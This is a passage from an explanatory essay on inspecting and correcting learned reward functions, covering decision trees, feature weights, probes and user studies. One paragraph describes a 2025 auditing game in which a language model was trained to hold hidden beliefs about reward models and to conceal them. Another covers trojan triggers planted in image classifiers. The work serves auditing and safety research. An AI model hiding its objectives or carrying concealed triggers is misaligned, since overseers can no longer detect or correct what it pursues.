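| Grid with digits 0 to 9 | 97% | 93% | 98% |
| Breakout | 29 | 17 | 49 |
| Beam Rider | 95 | 64 | 255 |

Using trees reduced performance slightly on the simple tasks and substantially on the two Atari games, where the more readable hard version did worst. On the larger grid, the tree was accurate but not easy to read. It had 15 branching points for ten digits, and Kalra and Brown found it difficult to work out how it sorted the images.

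Kalra and Brown found mistakes in the learned rewards by reading the trees. In CartPole, a cart has to balance a pole without leaving its track. They collected training data with random movements, so the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the edge, and the comparisons contained almost no information about the cart's position. The tree had learned to reward an upright pole but had no clear boundary at the edge of the track. Agents trained on the tree scored perfectly from the usual starting position, but when the cart started near the edge, they scored about 8 out of 200, compared with 185 for agents trained on the true reward. The neural network's reward had the same flaw, but Kalra and Brown could find it only by training and testing an agent.

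For Beam Rider, they sorted video frames by their probability of taking the tree's left branch and looked at the frames at both extremes, an idea they took from Bobu and colleagues' feature traces. The tree gave no reward to frames with a yellow flash, which appears when the player destroys an enemy ship or loses a life. The trained agents moved to one side of the screen and never fired.

In these tests, the people reading the trees already knew the true reward. Cart position was underspecified rather than missing, because it was one of the tree's two inputs. Kalra and Brown drew each branching point as a map with pole angle on one axis and cart position on the other, so readers could see that a boundary was missing. If position had not been an input, the map would have had no axis for it.

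### Whether the names are accurate

Go and colleagues print some of the scores behind their rewards, and a few cast doubt on the scoring. One answer wrongly attributes the *Mona Lisa* to a "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" in the late 18th century, yet GPT-3.5 gave it a factuality score 0.28 standard deviations above average. Another answer, to a question about what one could create with the programming language Java, was just "Robots", and its factuality score was 0.57 below average. This answer is too short to be helpful but isn't false, so the factuality score probably reflects detail as well as truth.

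The alternative to "Robots" was a full sentence about applications that run on a computer. Its factuality score was 2.26 higher, which, at a weight of 0.187, adds 0.42 to its advantage. That is nearly half of the total advantage from the five features that Go and colleagues list for this pair. A person reading the breakdown would conclude that the sentence got a higher reward mainly because it was more accurate, but the more likely reason is that it was longer and more detailed.

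The weights also depend on which model does the scoring. On the same dataset of human choices, readability has a weight of +0.184 with GPT-3.5 and −0.120 with Flan-T5. Go and colleagues note that most of the 14 features rank similarly with either model, but the two lists would give opposite impressions of whether people like readable answers.

A feature learned from traces can have the same problem, since it would still be labeled "laptop distance" if the network had learned the hand's tilt instead. The owner can check this by moving the laptop without tilting the hand, then tilting the hand without moving the laptop. Only the first change should affect the feature's value. It's harder to change an answer's factuality without also changing its length or style. A hand-written formula for laptop distance avoids mislabeling if the robot locates the laptop correctly.

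### Probing a trained network

Most reward models for text have no list of features that people can read, but a probe, which is a small classifier, can test whether a network's internal numbers contain a particular kind of information. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built probes for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each quality, they trained a linear classifier on each reward model's representation h of an answer, using roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled examples and keeping the reward model fixed.

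On the easier version of the test, the best reward model with 8 billion parameters averaged 79.6% accuracy, while Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary chat model, averaged 75.2%. Most of what the probes detected was therefore available without reward training. A successful probe also doesn't show that the reward uses the information. Suppose h = (2, 1), where the second number measures verbosity, and the reward is 3 × the first number. A probe could recover the verbosity perfectly, but the reward would be 6 whatever the verbosity was.

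A failed probe is more informative because the reward is itself a linear function of h. If no linear probe can separate harmful answers from harmless ones, no cut-off on the reward can either. The harmlessness probe for one reward model, UltraRM-13B, was right 54.5% of the time, compared with 78.1% for a chat model of the same size. Unless the probe was poorly trained, this reward model would be poor at distinguishing harmful answers from harmless ones.

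Huo and colleagues also try to identify which qualities a reward model relies on for a particular answer. They group the representations of labelled answers into clusters for each quality, then measure how close the new answer's representation is to the centre of each cluster. They interpret a short distance as reliance on that quality, but the distance depends only on the representation, not on how the network converts it into a reward. A more direct test is to change the representation and see whether the reward changes, as Fein and colleagues did when they removed the direction for length. Features from a sparse autoencoder need the same test before anyone treats their labels as explanations.

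### Searching for planted flaws

Researchers can test an inspection method by planting a flaw and asking people to find it. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) does this for image classifiers with 12 trojans, each a hidden response to a particular trigger. For example, adding a smiley emoji to any picture makes the classifier label the picture a bullfrog about 96% of the time. The paper first tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that influence a classifier. These often failed to reveal the trojans, even on images that contained the trigger.

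Some tools generate images to expose a classifier's triggers, so users don't need to already have the right picture. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which built on this benchmark, reports that crowdworkers had previously identified the trigger from eight options 49% of the time. Guessing would give 12.5%, so the tools helped, but people still missed about half the flaws. Their task was also easier than a robot owner's, because the owner has no short list of possible flaws that includes the right one.

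*Diff Mining* (2026) describes a 2025 auditing game in which researchers looked for a language model's hidden objective. The model had been trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models favour, including that they score recipes higher for containing chocolate, even where it is completely inappropriate. Further training taught it to conceal these beliefs. *Diff Mining* looks for words whose scores as the next word changed because of fine-tuning. It picked out "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language from another of the beliefs, among others. "AI" also ranked highly, which pointed to the beliefs' common theme.

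This is a good result for inspection because the model had been trained to hide what the method found. But the method found unusual beliefs that had been deliberately added to a language model. A reward model that slightly overvalues length because its annotators did may not produce such distinctive words, and if a feature is missing from the model, inspection has nothing to find.

### Correcting a weight and adding a feature

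The strongest practical argument for named features is that a person can fix a wrong weight without retraining. Suppose the coffee robot has learned a laptop weight of 0.2 instead of 2. The path around the laptop has a reward of 0.92 and the path over it has a reward of 1, so the robot goes over the laptop. If the owner changes the weight to 2, the path around has a reward of 2 and the path over still has a reward of 1, so the robot goes around without new demonstrations. The rubric-based reward in *From Constitutions to Control* had a similarly visible error, a positive weight on sycophancy.

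Edits are less predictable when features overlap. In the version of Go and colleagues' reward that uses Flan-T5, "readability" has a weight of −0.120 and "easy to understand" has a weight of +0.124. If both scores rise by one standard deviation, the reward rises by only 0.004. If a developer set the negative weight to zero, the same change in scores would raise the reward by 0.124, about 30 times as much. She might have meant only to remove an odd weight, but her edit would create a preference for simple language that the fitted reward hardly had.

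Repairing an omission takes more than one edit. The robot whose only feature was directness learned a weight of −0.6 for it because direct routes tended to pass near the laptop. If its owner adds closeness to the laptop with the correct weight of −2 but leaves the old weight alone, the robot will still avoid direct routes after she moves the laptop away, so it has to relearn the weight on directness too. She also has to notice the omission first. If the list of features contains only uprightness and lowness, she can compare it with what she cares about and may think of the laptop, but she is less likely to think of wet varnish unless the table has just been painted.

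Trees raise the same difficulty in a different form, and Kalra and Brown leave the repair of a flawed tree to future work.

People can also correct some opaque rewards without retraining. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) train a reward model to take a few example comparisons as input and adjust its scores to match. Its accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 60.5% to 70.8% as the number of examples grew. It can also balance conflicting preferences when the examples mix them. The training loss makes the model less confident when it has few examples. At the strongest setting they tried, the loss is lowest when the model gives the preferred answer a probability of 67% after one example and 94% after 16.

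This weakens the claim that people can correct a reward only if they can read it. An owner who can't explain why she avoids part of the table could still correct the reward by supplying examples. But she can't see what else those examples changed, while she could work out the effects of editing one weight in a short list.

### Inspecting a machine that copies

A machine that only copies demonstrations has no reward to inspect. People can watch it, inspect the rule it uses to choose actions, or go through the demonstrations and remove bad ones. The owner could check whether anyone ever carried a mug over her laptop. Researchers have trained decision trees to choose actions, and these may be easy to read. But Kalra and Brown point out that such explanations show what triggers an action, not why the machine learned to take it. An imitator may steer left because the laptop is on the right or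 because every demonstration went left, and the owner would have to move the laptop to find out. To correct the behaviour, she would normally record new demonstrations.

An obedient robot is easier to oversee in one respect, because its owner decides each action and can inspect an order before giving it. But its obedience doesn't help her predict what it would do without her.

### Reading compared with watching

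Some trials have compared people who see parts of a reward with people who see only behaviour. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues showed 124 people an agent making 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. Some participants saw bars for the future reward the agent expected from each type of event, such as damage to an enemy fort. The agent wrongly expected large penalties for harming its own side even when it attacked enemies. Only eight people pointed out this flaw. All eight had seen the bars, but most people who saw the bars missed it.

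Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked people what different agents prioritized, with 127 participants for a driving game and 159 for *Pacman*. In both games, people who saw still images with reward bars answered more accurately than people who watched clips. One driving agent got 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and participants were asked whether it preferred the first, preferred the second or was indifferent. Those with bars were right 44% or 55% of the time, depending on how the researchers chose the images. Those with clips were right 18% or 26% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing. The bars did not make people more confident or more satisfied than the clips did, so asking users which explanation they liked would have missed the difference in accuracy.

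These results favour readable rewards for judging the relative importance of known components. They don't show that readable rewards help people find omissions, because the experimenters listed the components and every list was complete. In the robot study by Merker and colleagues, naming a neglected feature helped people teach it and watching the robot did not, but the researchers also assumed that the feature was on the list. Sanneman and Shah expect readable weights to work better in simple tasks and examples of behaviour to work better in complex ones, but their paper proposes an experiment and reports no results.

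An experiment could test whether people notice when a learned reward omits something they care about. Participants would teach a robot arm to do chores on a cluttered table according to their own preferences. Some of the learned rewards would lack things the participants cared about, while others would be complete so that the experimenters could count false alarms. One group would then read the named features and weights, another would watch the robot in varied scenes, and a third would do both, with the same total time for each group. Everyone would list what the robot had failed to take into account, and independent judges would check each item against the reward.

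If 60% of readers and 40% of viewers found a given omission, the trial would need just under 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. If the readers did better, that would support using named features for oversight. If the viewers did as well or better, developers could get the same protection from an opaque reward and a good set of test scenes. Participants should also try to repair the omissions they found, and the experimenters should test the repaired robots in scenes nobody had seen.
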